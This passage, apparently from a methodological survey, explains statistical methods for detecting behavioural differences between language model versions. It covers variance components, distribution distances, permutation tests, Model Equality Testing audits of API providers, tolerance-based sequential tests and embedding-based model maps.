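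If the same three judges score both versions, their strictness cancels out of the comparison, just as the general effect of a prompt does. The 43.8% component, the largest in a study of safety scores, may therefore be irrelevant to whether the scores have changed, provided the judges stay the same. A judge's tendency to favour one version doesn't cancel, and Messing's framework doesn't yet include that interaction.

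Messing's warning about large samples still applies here. Using matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, he checked how often 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over three judges and five wordings. With 2,000 matches, they did so only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 matches, because the extra data had narrowed the intervals around the result of one particular set-up.

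### The thin evidence on system messages

Few studies estimate how differently models respond to a change of system message. The closest is probably Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which models carry out tasks on a computer. He used results from 17 models under six harnesses, the programs that give a model its system message and tools and run it step by step. The model-by-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Two models tested under one harness would therefore have to differ by about 10 points before anyone could expect the result to hold under other harnesses, even with unlimited tasks. The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring leaderboard models, and Messing's wider intervals separate none. A harness includes much more than a system message, though, so 3.5 points is probably too high for the message alone.

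Some measures of character may be less sensitive to the system message than others. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) gave models a political persona in the system message and then had users with various identities and opinions talk to them. The persona explained much of a model's political position, but at most 1.3% of the variance in how far a user could move it. A score based on that movement would cancel most of the persona's effect. The analysis treats each model separately, so it doesn't show whether two versions would react to the same persona in the same way.

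### Why percentages don't carry over

A share of variance depends on everything else in the study, because the total is its denominator. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, gives a striking example. He collected 12,933 answers about 20 brands, in eight languages, and a program scored how positive or negative each answer was. He then repeated the analysis without the English answers:

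| | All languages | Without English |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.0415 | 0.0145 |
| Language | 0.0110 (26.5%) | 0.0007 (5.1%) |
| Brand | 0.00061 (1.5%) | 0.00032 (2.2%) |

Dropping English cut the total variance by 65%. The variance due to brands fell by almost half, but their share rose by half because the total fell further, so the larger share doesn't mean that brands mattered more in the other languages. Dropping any other language hardly changed the share due to language. The scoring program may be responsible for the effect of English, because English was the only one of the eight languages in the data that its makers had used to train it to recognise sentiment. It labelled 36% of the English answers negative and 0.7% of the others. A variance component can't show whether the answers differed in sentiment or the program scored them differently.

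A single model or prompt can also change the shares substantially. In Haase and colleagues' data, Gemini 3 Pro was far more original than the other 11 models, and removing it would halve the variance between the models' averages. If the other components stayed the same, the model share would fall from 41% to about 25%, and the prompt share would rise from 36% to about 46%. When Messing tested models on multiple-choice questions, four prompt wordings together contributed 2.7% of the variance. He excluded a fifth wording, which didn't ask the model to answer with a letter and led to many answers being cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

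The shares of variance also depend on the trait being measured. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven models scored the same 1,946 earnings-call transcripts. Real differences between transcripts, on which the models agreed, made up 74% of the variance for positive or negative tone but 13% for integrity. An evaluator therefore can't use variance components measured for flattery to plan a study of honesty.

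The problem is worse for versions of one model, because they usually resemble each other more than models from different companies do. When Anand kept only ten current leading models, the share of variance due to the model fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of his four sets of questions. A version change can therefore matter even if its share is small, and a large share in a study of models from 12 companies is little evidence about the next update. It is better to report each component in the units of the score than as a share, and to list the prompts and models used to estimate it.

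Small components also need careful interpretation. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether models encourage users to treat them as companions, using simulated users with four different characters. Character accounted for only 3.1% of the random variance, but its standard deviation was 20% of the residual standard deviation, and the researchers had decided beforehand to call it negligible only below 15%. They reported it as a minor component and warned that the estimate rests on only four characters.

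### The smallest difference a design can detect

Variance components can be used for planning by converting them into a minimum detectable difference. Anand defines this as 1.96 times the standard error of the gap, which is the smallest observed gap that would count as significant. In the worked example, it is 0.69 points for one prompt and one system message, 0.26 for the 20 × 5 design and 0.13 for the 40 × 20 design.

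If the true gap were exactly that size, the evaluator would miss it half the time, because chance would push the observed gap below the threshold. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, which makes the three figures 0.99, 0.37 and 0.19. Only the largest design could be expected to find a true gap of 0.20. Failing to find one with a smaller design would not show that the versions are alike. Showing that requires a separate test with an equivalence margin.

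Anand's measurements suggest that many published comparisons fall short of even the lower standard. With a single judge, he puts the minimum detectable difference at 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the set of questions. The median improvement in 60 results he collected from papers was 0.28 points. He cautions that most of those papers used their own tests, whose precision he hadn't measured. His figures also allow for another judge scoring the systems differently, so they are too strict for a claim about one particular judge.

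Adding questions barely lowers the standard error when another facet, such as the system message, has only one condition, because that facet's share of the error doesn't shrink. In the worked example, an evaluator with one system message and unlimited prompts would still have a standard error of √(2 × 0.02), or 0.20, and couldn't count on detecting a gap smaller than 0.56.

An evaluator can often get below such a floor with the fewest runs by pairing each prompt with its own system message, instead of combining every prompt with every system message, and giving the same pairs to both versions. With one run per pair on each version, the variance of the average gap is 2 × (0.04 + 0.02 + 0.25)/n for n pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.079, compared with 0.130 for the 20 × 5 design with the same number of runs. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.20 requires 122 runs per version,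 compared with the 800 used in the 40 × 20 design. The paired design can't separate variation caused by prompts from variation caused by system messages, so the evaluator still needs a small crossed pilot for that. Someone also has to write 122 realistic, distinct system messages, which may cost more than the runs.

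## How can a test compare two versions' whole distributions of answers?

An average can stay the same while the answers behind it change. Suppose someone rates answers to one prompt for flattery from 1 to 5, and the ratings of two versions have these long-run shares:

| Rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Version B | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% |

Both versions average 3.0, but B is extremely flattering in one conversation out of five and blunter in the rest, where its ratings average 2.5. A test that compares the averages would report a change only about 5% of the time, its false-alarm rate, no matter how many runs the evaluator collected. A chi-square test, which compares how often each rating occurs, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change with 22 runs of each version.

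Comparing the standard deviations, 0.63 and 1.10, would also work here, but different distributions can have the same average and standard deviation. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bell curve and a Poisson distribution (a distribution of counts) that both have an average and standard deviation of 1. If scores below zero are unsafe, about 16% of the bell curve's scores are unsafe, compared with none of the Poisson's.

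Changes on different questions can also cancel out, as many did between the Llama versions that Cacioli compared. A paired t-test only checks whether the average change is zero. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that this test often missed such canceling changes when paraphrasing caused them.

### Measures of distance between distributions

Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that versions A and B give answer y. Total variation is

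TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

In the example it is 0.4, which is also the largest difference between the versions in the probability of any set of answers. That difference occurs for ratings of 2 or 5, which A gives in 20% of runs and B gives in 60%.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M(y) = (P(y) + Q(y))/2:

JS = ½ Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y)/M(y))

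It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common, and it is 0.24 in the example. The value is the average number of bits of information an answer gives about which version wrote it, if the answer is equally likely to come from either version.

The Wasserstein distance, unlike the previous two measures, takes into account that a rating of 5 is closer to 4 than to 1. If each distribution were a heap of sand, it would be the smallest average distance you could move the sand to turn one heap into the other. Turning A into B means moving 20% of the sand from 3 to 2 and 20% from 4 to 5, so the distance is 0.4 points. If the scale ran to 10 and B's most flattering answers scored 10 instead of 5, the Wasserstein distance would rise to 1.4 points, while the total variation would still be 0.4.

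The energy distance needs only the differences between pairs of answers. If X and X′ are two independent answers from A, and Y and Y′ are two from B, it is

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where E stands for the average. In the example, two ratings from different versions differ by 0.96 on average, two from A by 0.64 and two from B by 1.12. The energy distance is therefore 1.92 − 0.64 − 1.12, or 0.16. For numerical scores it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

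Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces the differences with a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are. Its square is

E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

If k is 1 for equal ratings and 0 otherwise, the formula also happens to give 0.16 in the example. If k is minus the absolute difference between two answers, the formula becomes the energy distance. The kernel k determines which changes MMD can detect.

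In a classifier two-sample test, the evaluator trains a program on some of the answers, labelled by version, and checks how many of the remaining answers it assigns to the right version. If the versions are identical, it will be right about half the time. The best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which is 70% in the example. A program would reach it by assigning every 2 and 5 to B and everything else to A. The evaluator doesn't have to know in advance what kind of difference to look for. But an accuracy near 50% may only mean that the program was too weak or had too few answers to train on.

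Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence are hard to estimate for free text. Nearly every answer is unique at ordinary temperatures, so two sets of answers from the same version would share almost none and would appear completely different. The evaluator has to sort the answers into categories or score them before using either measure. Energy distance and MMD can compare the text directly, given a way to measure how alike two answers are, such as the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning).

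### A permutation test, step by step

Estimates of these distances vary by chance, so an evaluator needs to know how large a distance to expect when nothing has changed. A permutation test estimates this by repeatedly shuffling the version labels and recomputing the distance. For example, if each version has answered the same 25 prompts ten times, the evaluator can shuffle the labels among the 20 answers to each prompt.

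1. For each prompt, compute the distance between A's ten answers and B's ten answers, and average the 25 distances.
2. For each prompt, pool the 20 answers and deal them at random into two new sets of ten.
3. Compute the average distance again from the new sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled distances.
5. Count how many of these are at least as large as the real distance, add one, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

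If 12 of the 999 shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The count includes the real arrangement because, if the versions don't differ, the labels are arbitrary and all 1,000 arrangements are equally likely. Shuffling requires no extra runs, unlike a same-version baseline.

The evaluator has to shuffle answers within each prompt. If all 500 answers were pooled, a shuffled set could end up with 14 answers about a poem and only 6 about a business plan. Differences between topics would then increase the shuffled distances but not the real one, so the test would miss more real changes. If several answers come from one conversation, the evaluator has to move the whole conversation together. If the runs took place over several days, the evaluator should also shuffle only within each day.

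The evaluator also has to shuffle answers individually. Cacioli seems to have swapped all of a prompt's answers at once instead. The result applies only to the prompts used.

Very small samples can't give a significant result. With three runs of each version on one prompt, there are only 20 ways to assign the six answers to the two versions, three to each. Swapping the two version labels leaves the distance unchanged, so at least two of the 20 assignments match the observed distance, and the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 10%. Adding a second prompt with three runs of each version lowers the minimum to 4/400, or 1%.

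### Model Equality Testing

Several companies may serve the same open model, and some save money by storing its weights with fewer digits, which changes its answers slightly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether a provider's answers come from the same distribution as those of a trusted copy. The same test can compare a provider's answers now with its answers a month ago.

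Its kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. "Your plan is good" and "Your plan is risky" match in three of four positions. This is quick to compute, but an extra word at the start of an answer shifts all the later ones and can remove every match. With this kernel, the test also compares only how often each token appears at each position. If one version answered "good plan" and "bad idea" equally often, and another answered "good idea" and "bad plan" equally often, the distance between them would be zero.

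Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia articles in five languages, at a temperature of 1 and for up to 50 tokens. They compared the original weights of five open models with compressed or watermarked variants (a watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words that identifies a text as machine-written). With an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, or 250 in all, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The median conceals wide variation, as these detection rates for two of the models show:

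| Change | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 62% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 93% | 100% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 79% | 8% |
| None (false alarms) | 5% | 5% |

A kernel that recognised only identical answers detected almost nothing at this sample size, because identical answers are so rare.

The results for fine-tuning are more relevant to new versions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, and the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through them, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In a harder set-up that compared characters instead of tokens, the test distinguished Llama 3 8B from its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, in 76% or 83% of trials, depending on which model was the reference. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from ten to 50 in this set-up raised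 the detection rate for the 8-bit Llama 3 8B from 30% to 96%.

Differences in settings are even easier to detect. When one set of answers was generated at temperature 1 and the other at 0.5 or 1.5, the test detected the difference at least 97% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers used the test to audit nine companies that served four Llama models through a total of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one company's access point to one model). They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed both from those of the full-precision weights and from those of the same weights stored in 16 bits. Eleven failed: all four of Amazon Bedrock's, all four of Perplexity's, two of Groq's and one of Fireworks AI's. No audit of a single task cost more than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and reports that he did not share the results with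 the company before publication.)

A failed test doesn't show that a model has got worse. The test flagged Fireworks' and Groq's endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B, but on a set of programming exercises, Fireworks' endpoint got 68% right and Groq's got 26%, compared with 67% for the full-precision weights. Across pairs of implementations, larger distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate (R² = 0.39). An evaluator who gets a significant result still has to read or score some answers to find out what has changed.

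Other tests need fewer answers from the provider. Karvonen and colleagues describe one by Zhu and colleagues that takes a single answer per prompt from the provider and about 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It uses the copy's probabilities to rank the provider's answer among the copy's answers. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely. Because the test needs those probabilities, it suits open models better than commercial ones.

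### When the software changes and the weights don't

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the distance between two copies of the same model can be large if different software serves them, and conclude that such tests "cannot be fully trusted". Their evidence on distances is weak. They cite Gao and colleagues' results for Together AI, but Together AI passed that audit on every model and task.

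In their own, more informative experiment, they sent 100 prompts to several providers of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B at temperature zero and ran the same models themselves. The outputs never matched exactly. But rounding differences are enough to produce different texts at temperature zero, and they may barely affect the distribution of answers at ordinary temperatures. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against exact matching than against MMD.

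Still, a difference in serving software alone can produce a significant result. An evaluator who wants to attribute a change to the weights but can't hold the software constant has to measure how much the same weights' answers vary across different software. Gao and colleagues allowed for one such difference by accepting two levels of precision. An evaluator could accept more set-ups in the same way and report a change only if the answers differ from those of every accepted set-up.

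Cai and colleagues also found that the test is weak when only a small share of answers comes from a different version, as can happen when a provider introduces one gradually. They mixed answers from two 70-billion-weight Llama models with answers from their 8-bit variants. When the variants supplied a fifth of the answers, the test did no better than chance. This is expected because the squared MMD shrinks with the square of the variants' share, so at 20% it is only 4% of its full size. A test of a model's endpoint could therefore easily miss a new version that handles one request in five.

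In the same study, Cai and colleagues trained four types of classifier to tell 8-bit variants of four models from the originals. With 10,000 answers from each variant and each original, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Sun and colleagues had earlier reached about 98% with different companies' models and about 80% with larger and smaller models from the same series. Cai and colleagues conclude that the compressed models' answers have no distinguishing features that such classifiers can use. That may be true of single answers, but Gao and colleagues' test detected the 8-bit variants of the same size of Llama almost every time with only 250 answers. Their test compared answers to the same prompt with each other, and it used a temperature of 1 instead of 0.6. Either of these may explain the different result. A classifier's failure to tell two versions apart is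 therefore weak evidence that they are alike.

### The trouble with testing for exact equality

Two versions with different weights almost certainly have slightly different distributions of answers. The null hypothesis of exact equality is therefore false before the evaluator collects any data, and whether a test rejects it depends mostly on the number of runs. If one version answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time and another 51%, about 39,000 runs of each would give an 80% chance of a significant result, though very few users would care about that difference. Even the same weights can have slightly different probabilities on two types of chip, so a large enough test could reject equality when nobody has changed the model.

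One remedy is to allow for a tolerance. Richter and colleagues first turn each answer into a score between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. Their null hypothesis is

D(P, Q) ≤ ε

where P and Q are now the distributions of scores from the old and new versions, D is a distance between them, and ε is the largest distance that the evaluator is willing to ignore. With ε = 0 this becomes a test of exact equality.

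The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each new prompt, both versions answer once, giving a score b for the old version and b′ for the new one. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, tries to give higher values to the old version's scores than to the new one's. The wealth then changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

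The evaluator stops and reports a change as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate α of 5%. The values of φ stay between −½ and ½, so the wealth never falls to zero. The distance D is the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If D is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never more than 1, so the bettor can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

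An evaluator can therefore check the result after every batch and stop early. With an ordinary test, this would raise the false-alarm rate, because each extra check could produce a significant result by chance.

The larger the tolerance ε, the more prompts the test needs to detect a change. Suppose that with ε = 0 the wealth typically grows by 1% per prompt. It will reach 20 after about 300 prompts. With ε = 0.0038, a value that the researchers used, it will take about 490. With ε = 0.01, the wealth will shrink slightly, and the test will probably never report a change.

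### Toxicity tests with and without a tolerance

In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on harmful answers to undo their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints (copies of the weights at different stages) of each. They compared every checkpoint with the original model, using prompts that tend to provoke toxic answers and software that scores toxicity. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further away. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. They repeated that check only 24 times per model, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence of a low false-alarm rate than the measured rate is.

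They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code, and its answers became more toxic. To choose the tolerance ε, they measured the distance between the original model and itself under different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7, and got 0.0038. With that tolerance, the test still detected all five fine-tuned models every time. The detection rate fell, as expected, when they raised ε towards a model's real distance from the original.

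One translation test used a tolerance, ε, of 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with a plain prompt and Llama 3 with worked examples in the prompt. The test then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model built for many languages, and detected a difference in nearly all of 32 trials after 100 prompts. Setting the tolerance this way is useful because the test then checks whether changing the model has a larger effect than changing the prompt. This was an easy case, though, because Aya's average translation score was 0.30 and Llama's was 0.17.

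The distance is hard to interpret because it depends on the network that the evaluator trains. For some checkpoints, the estimate kept growing as the network received more data, until the data ran out. An ε of 0.0038 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in how toxic the answers are. A company that can state the smallest meaningful difference in points on a scale would do better to use those points.

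The test can also miss a change that a comparison within prompts would find, because the network receives scores but not prompts. If a new version became more toxic about politics and less toxic about sport by the same amount, the overall distribution of scores might not change. The researchers acknowledge that the test also isn't designed for rare behaviours like backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a specific trigger. As with other tests, failing to find a change doesn't show that the versions are alike. Showing that requires a different procedure, such as two one-sided tests.

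### A null hypothesis that includes rewordings

Another remedy is to widen the null hypothesis to include the variation that rewording causes. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time, but 94.8% when the name was written "R.A. Fisher". (One description of the experiment suggests that the ending also changed, from "great" to "a great man".) They ran each question 168,700 times, but about 210 runs of each would have given an 80% chance of a significant result. So a test of equality can flag a meaningless edit even with a modest sample.

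In place of a single question, their null hypothesis has a set of questions that the user considers equivalent. The test samples m of them, runs each one r times, and records the share of "yes" answers, p̂(1) to p̂(m). It then runs the new question r times to get its share, p̂′, and computes

T = the smallest of |p̂(j) − p̂′| over all m rewordings

The new question counts as different only if T exceeds a threshold, so its share must be far from the share of every sampled rewording.

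They wrote 72 versions of the Fisher question, varying his title and the form of his name, replacing "was a" with "worked as a", and sometimes calling him a biostatistician. In one trial, the estimated shares of "yes" ranged from 90% to 100%, and the threshold was 8.5 points. The test rarely flagged the dots in "R.A.", but it could detect the effect of calling Fisher a eugenicist. It needed more runs to detect the effect of calling him a geneticist, which changed the answers less.

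The main obstacle is the number of runs required. The paper's smallest budget with a guaranteed false-alarm rate below 10% was 2 million runs. Generating all the answers took about 100 hours on one powerful chip and cost about $200, and a large commercial model would cost far more. The guarantee requires so many runs because it covers the worst case, and one of its terms, 2m/√r, shrinks slowly as r grows. In the trial with the threshold of 8.5 points, m was 26 and r was 192,307, so this term alone was 12%, above the 10% target. The actual false-alarm rate is probably much lower, since the paper's simulations show the limits are often loose.

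The theory also assumes that the shares of "yes" are spread evenly across their range, which isn't true in Acharyya and colleagues' own data. So far the method covers only yes-or-no answers, and they leave a version for longer answers to future work. They did try an ordinary energy-distance test on longer answers about Fisher, but it again rejected equality too often when only the dots had changed.

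### From rewordings to versions

Acharyya and colleagues compare questions put to a single model. Applying their rule directly to versions could hide a real change. Suppose version A answers "yes" to three wordings of a question 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and version B answers "yes" to the same wordings 45%, 60% and 75% of the time. B says "yes" 15 points less often under every wording, but the rule would find no difference for the last two, because A produces each of those shares under a different wording.

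An extension to versions would therefore have to give both versions the same wordings and compare them wording by wording. It could use two averages:

version distance = average distance between A and B on the same wording

wording distance = average distance between two wordings on the same version

The null hypothesis would be that the distance between versions is no larger than the distance between wordings. The evaluator has to measure the wording distance for both versions. Sampling noise inflates many distance estimates, so both average distances need an estimator that corrects for it. MMD has such an estimator, which leaves out comparisons of an answer with itself.

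Shuffling the version labels would no longer give a valid p-value, because the versions can differ under this null hypothesis. The evaluator could instead resample whole questions, each with all its wordings and runs, and calculate a confidence interval for the version distance minus the wording distance. This requires many different questions, because testing many wordings of one question about Fisher provides little information about sensitivity to wording on other questions.

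Even this test would not flag the 15-point fall, because the wordings differ by more than that, 20 points on average. Whether that is the right result depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether a published finding would survive a change of wording may be happy to ignore the fall. A company whose users type all three wordings would see "yes" answers drop from 75% to 60% overall, and it should test the average gap directly. Both need to settle the list of rewordings before seeing any answers, because each unusual rewording can widen the range of differences the null hypothesis allows and make a real change harder to detect.

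## Do distances between embedded answers measure a change of character?

Rating thousands of answers for flattery or caution is slow, so some researchers instead compute how far apart two models' answers are. They use an encoder (also called an embedding model), a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. Developers train encoders to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, "You should see a doctor" is close to "I'd recommend a medical check-up" and far from "Preheat the oven".

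To compare versions A and B, an evaluator gives both the same n prompts, embeds every answer, measures the straight-line distance between the two answers to each prompt, and averages the results:

mean paired distance = (1/n) Σ ‖a(i) − b(i)‖

Here a(i) and b(i) are the embedded answers to prompt i, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. The evaluator has to pair answers by prompt because topic strongly affects an embedding. Answers about a poem and about income tax lie far apart even if the same version wrote both. The method doesn't need an answer key or a list of traits, so it can pick up changes that nobody thought to look for.

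### Thirty-two models on 10,000 prompts

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, used this distance to map 32 models from six families, such as Claude and Llama. The models were released between 2019 (GPT-2) and 2026. Each model gave one answer to each of 10,000 questions from 13 public tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and programming. The encoder turned each answer into 4,096 numbers.

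The researchers computed two other distances. The first reduces the 10,000 distances for each pair of models to the one pattern that explains the most variation among pairs (the first principal component). The second, the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, compares how each model's answers are arranged among themselves, ignoring which answer belongs to which prompt. It takes so much computing that they used only 256 prompts.

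| Distance | Models with their nearest neighbour in the same family | Rank correlation with mean paired distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean paired distance | 21 of 32 | 1 |
| First principal component | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

If neighbours were chosen at random, about 5 of the 32 would be in the same family, so all three distances reflect family resemblance. The distance between families also fell with release date (correlation −0.52), which suggests that models from different companies are becoming more alike.

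To check that these results didn't depend on the encoder, Qiao and colleagues embedded all 320,000 answers again with three smaller encoders. The new rankings of the 496 pairs of models correlated with the original ranking at 0.92 to 0.93, and between 19 and 22 models had a neighbour in their own family. All four encoders also produced the same two outliers, GPT-2 and, more surprisingly, Qwen 2.5 72B from 2024. This is good evidence that the map isn't an artifact of one encoder. But all four encoders were applied to the same answers, so the check can't show how the results would change if the models answered again.

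### The distance from a version to itself

The mean paired distance between two sets of answers from the same version is above zero unless the version always gives the same answer to the same prompt, as with other distances that ignore direction. The distance between two versions, measured with one answer per prompt, therefore includes sampling noise. Using more prompts makes the measurement more precise, but even 10,000 prompts don't remove the noise's contribution.

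The energy distance corrects for this by subtracting each version's distance from itself. If the mean distance between answers from A and B is 7.0, and the mean distances within A and within B are 6.5 and 6.1, the energy distance is

2 × 7.0 − 6.5 − 6.1 = 1.4

The two within-version distances average 6.3, so 6.3 of a between-version distance of 7.0 would be there even if nothing had changed, though 7.0 may look like a big change. To measure the within-version distances, the evaluator needs at least two answers per prompt from each version.

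Without this correction, a version whose answers vary little seems closer to other versions than it is. Suppose that a third version, C, gives nearly the same answer each time, with a within-version distance of 2.5, and that its mean distance from A is 6.0. On the uncorrected measure, C is closer to A than B is. But C's energy distance from A is 2 × 6.0 − 6.5 − 2.5 = 3.0, about twice B's.

Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their distances include this kind of variability, and a formula in their appendix has a separate term for each model's spread. But they didn't measure the spread or report the temperature, so it's hard to guess how large it was. Their closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, are 6.8 apart. Most of that distance would reflect a real difference between the models if each model's answers were typically 1 apart from one run to the next, but the two would be almost indistinguishable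 if that figure were 6.5.

Their measurements of how far each family moved from one release to the next need the same check, and so does the claim that families are converging. If newer models vary less from run to run, the uncorrected distances between them would fall even if their typical answers stayed as different as before. The researchers found that several recent reasoning models give more tightly clustered answers, but they measured this across different prompts, so it doesn't show how much answers to the same prompt vary. The finding that models resemble others in their family is probably less affected by this problem, because sampling noise is independent from model to model and would tend to make the steadiest models the nearest neighbours of all the others, whatever their family.

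### The data kernel perspective space

Averaging several answers to each prompt before measuring the distance also reduces sampling noise. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, describe a way to draw a map of models like this:

1. Put m prompts to every model r times and embed all the answers.
2. Average the r embeddings for each model and prompt.
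3. For each pair of models, square the distance between their averages on each prompt, add up the squares, take the square root, and rescale it for the number of prompts.
4. Place the models on a map with only a few dimensions so that the distances on the map match those from step 3 as closely as possible.

The last step, multidimensional scaling, can reconstruct a map of a country from a table of distances between its towns. The table doesn't show which way is north, so the map could be rotated or mirrored, and its axes have no meaning of their own.

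Averaging reduces the noise without removing it. For squared distances the arithmetic is exact:

expected squared distance = (distance between true averages)² + (S_A + S_B)/r

S_A and S_B measure how widely each version's answers scatter around their average, and each equals half the mean squared distance between two answers from that version. If the 7.0, 6.5 and 6.1 above are root-mean-square distances, S_A is 21.1, S_B is 18.6, and the true averages are 3.0 apart. The distances on the map would then be roughly:

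| Answers averaged per prompt | A and B | A and itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 0 |

Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, prove that the map is consistent. For a fixed set of models and prompts, its distances approach the true ones as r grows (strictly, along some sequence of growing values of r). The true distances are those that unlimited answers to those prompts would give with that encoder. Other prompts or another encoder would have a different true map.

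Their theorems for a growing number of prompts guarantee less than they seem to. They divide the combined distance by m, but it normally grows only with √m. If the embeddings are bounded, all the distances then shrink to zero as prompts are added, and the estimated map matches the true one only because both collapse to a point. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, divide by √m instead, which avoids the problem. They also limit the error in the matrix from which the map is drawn. For n models, with high probability,

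error ≤ c₁n/√(mr) + c₂/r

Adding prompts shrinks the first term but not the second, so a thousand prompts with one answer each still leave some noise.

The same paper gives a rule for deciding whether two models differ. If every point on the map is within κ of its true position, two points more than 2κ apart must have different true positions. But κ depends on constants that an evaluator doesn't know. In their simulations, the researchers chose a value of 0.0005 for one of them.

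*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) presents a more practical test of whether one model changed between two dates, a permutation test based on how far the model moved on the map. In simulations, the test gave false alarms 5–10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Using separate answers to draw the map and to test for change lowered the rate to about 5% but somewhat reduced the test's power.

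Helm and colleagues used only one answer per prompt in their 2024 experiments, which included detecting whether a model had been fine-tuned on sensitive material. Noise does less harm in detecting such fine-tuning because it scatters models in all directions, while the sensitive material shifts many of them in a similar direction. Testing a classifier on models with known labels shows whether it can find that direction. Using the distance between two particular points as evidence of a change still requires the same-version check.

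The map also shows only differences between average answers, so it can miss a change that doesn't affect the average. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) allows the energy distance to replace the distance between averages for each prompt. The energy distance can detect such a change if there are enough repeated answers.

### How much the encoder matters

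Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) build the within-version comparison into their test in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They collect several answers to a prompt under each of two conditions, which can be two wordings or two models. They then compute the cosine similarity (how closely two embeddings point in the same direction) for every pair of answers within the first condition and for every pair across the two. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities, and they get a p-value by shuffling the answers.

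In their main experiment, they added a role such as "Act as a doctor" to a question about healthcare. They expected the four medical roles to leave the answers alone and the four others to change them. With Ada, an OpenAI encoder, the results for GPT-3.5 nearly fitted that expectation. None of the medical roles had a significant effect, and three of the others did. With three other encoders, all eight roles had significant effects. These are five of the eight, with asterisks for p-values below 0.05:

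| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.08* | 0.05* |
| Robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

An evaluator using Ada would have reported that medical roles don't affect GPT-3.5, while any of the other encoders would have led them to report an effect. The roles probably did change the answers slightly, but the test with Ada was too weak to detect it. Ada's effect sizes for those roles are larger than the other encoders' but not significant, so the formula would probably produce most of each effect size even if the answers hadn't changed.

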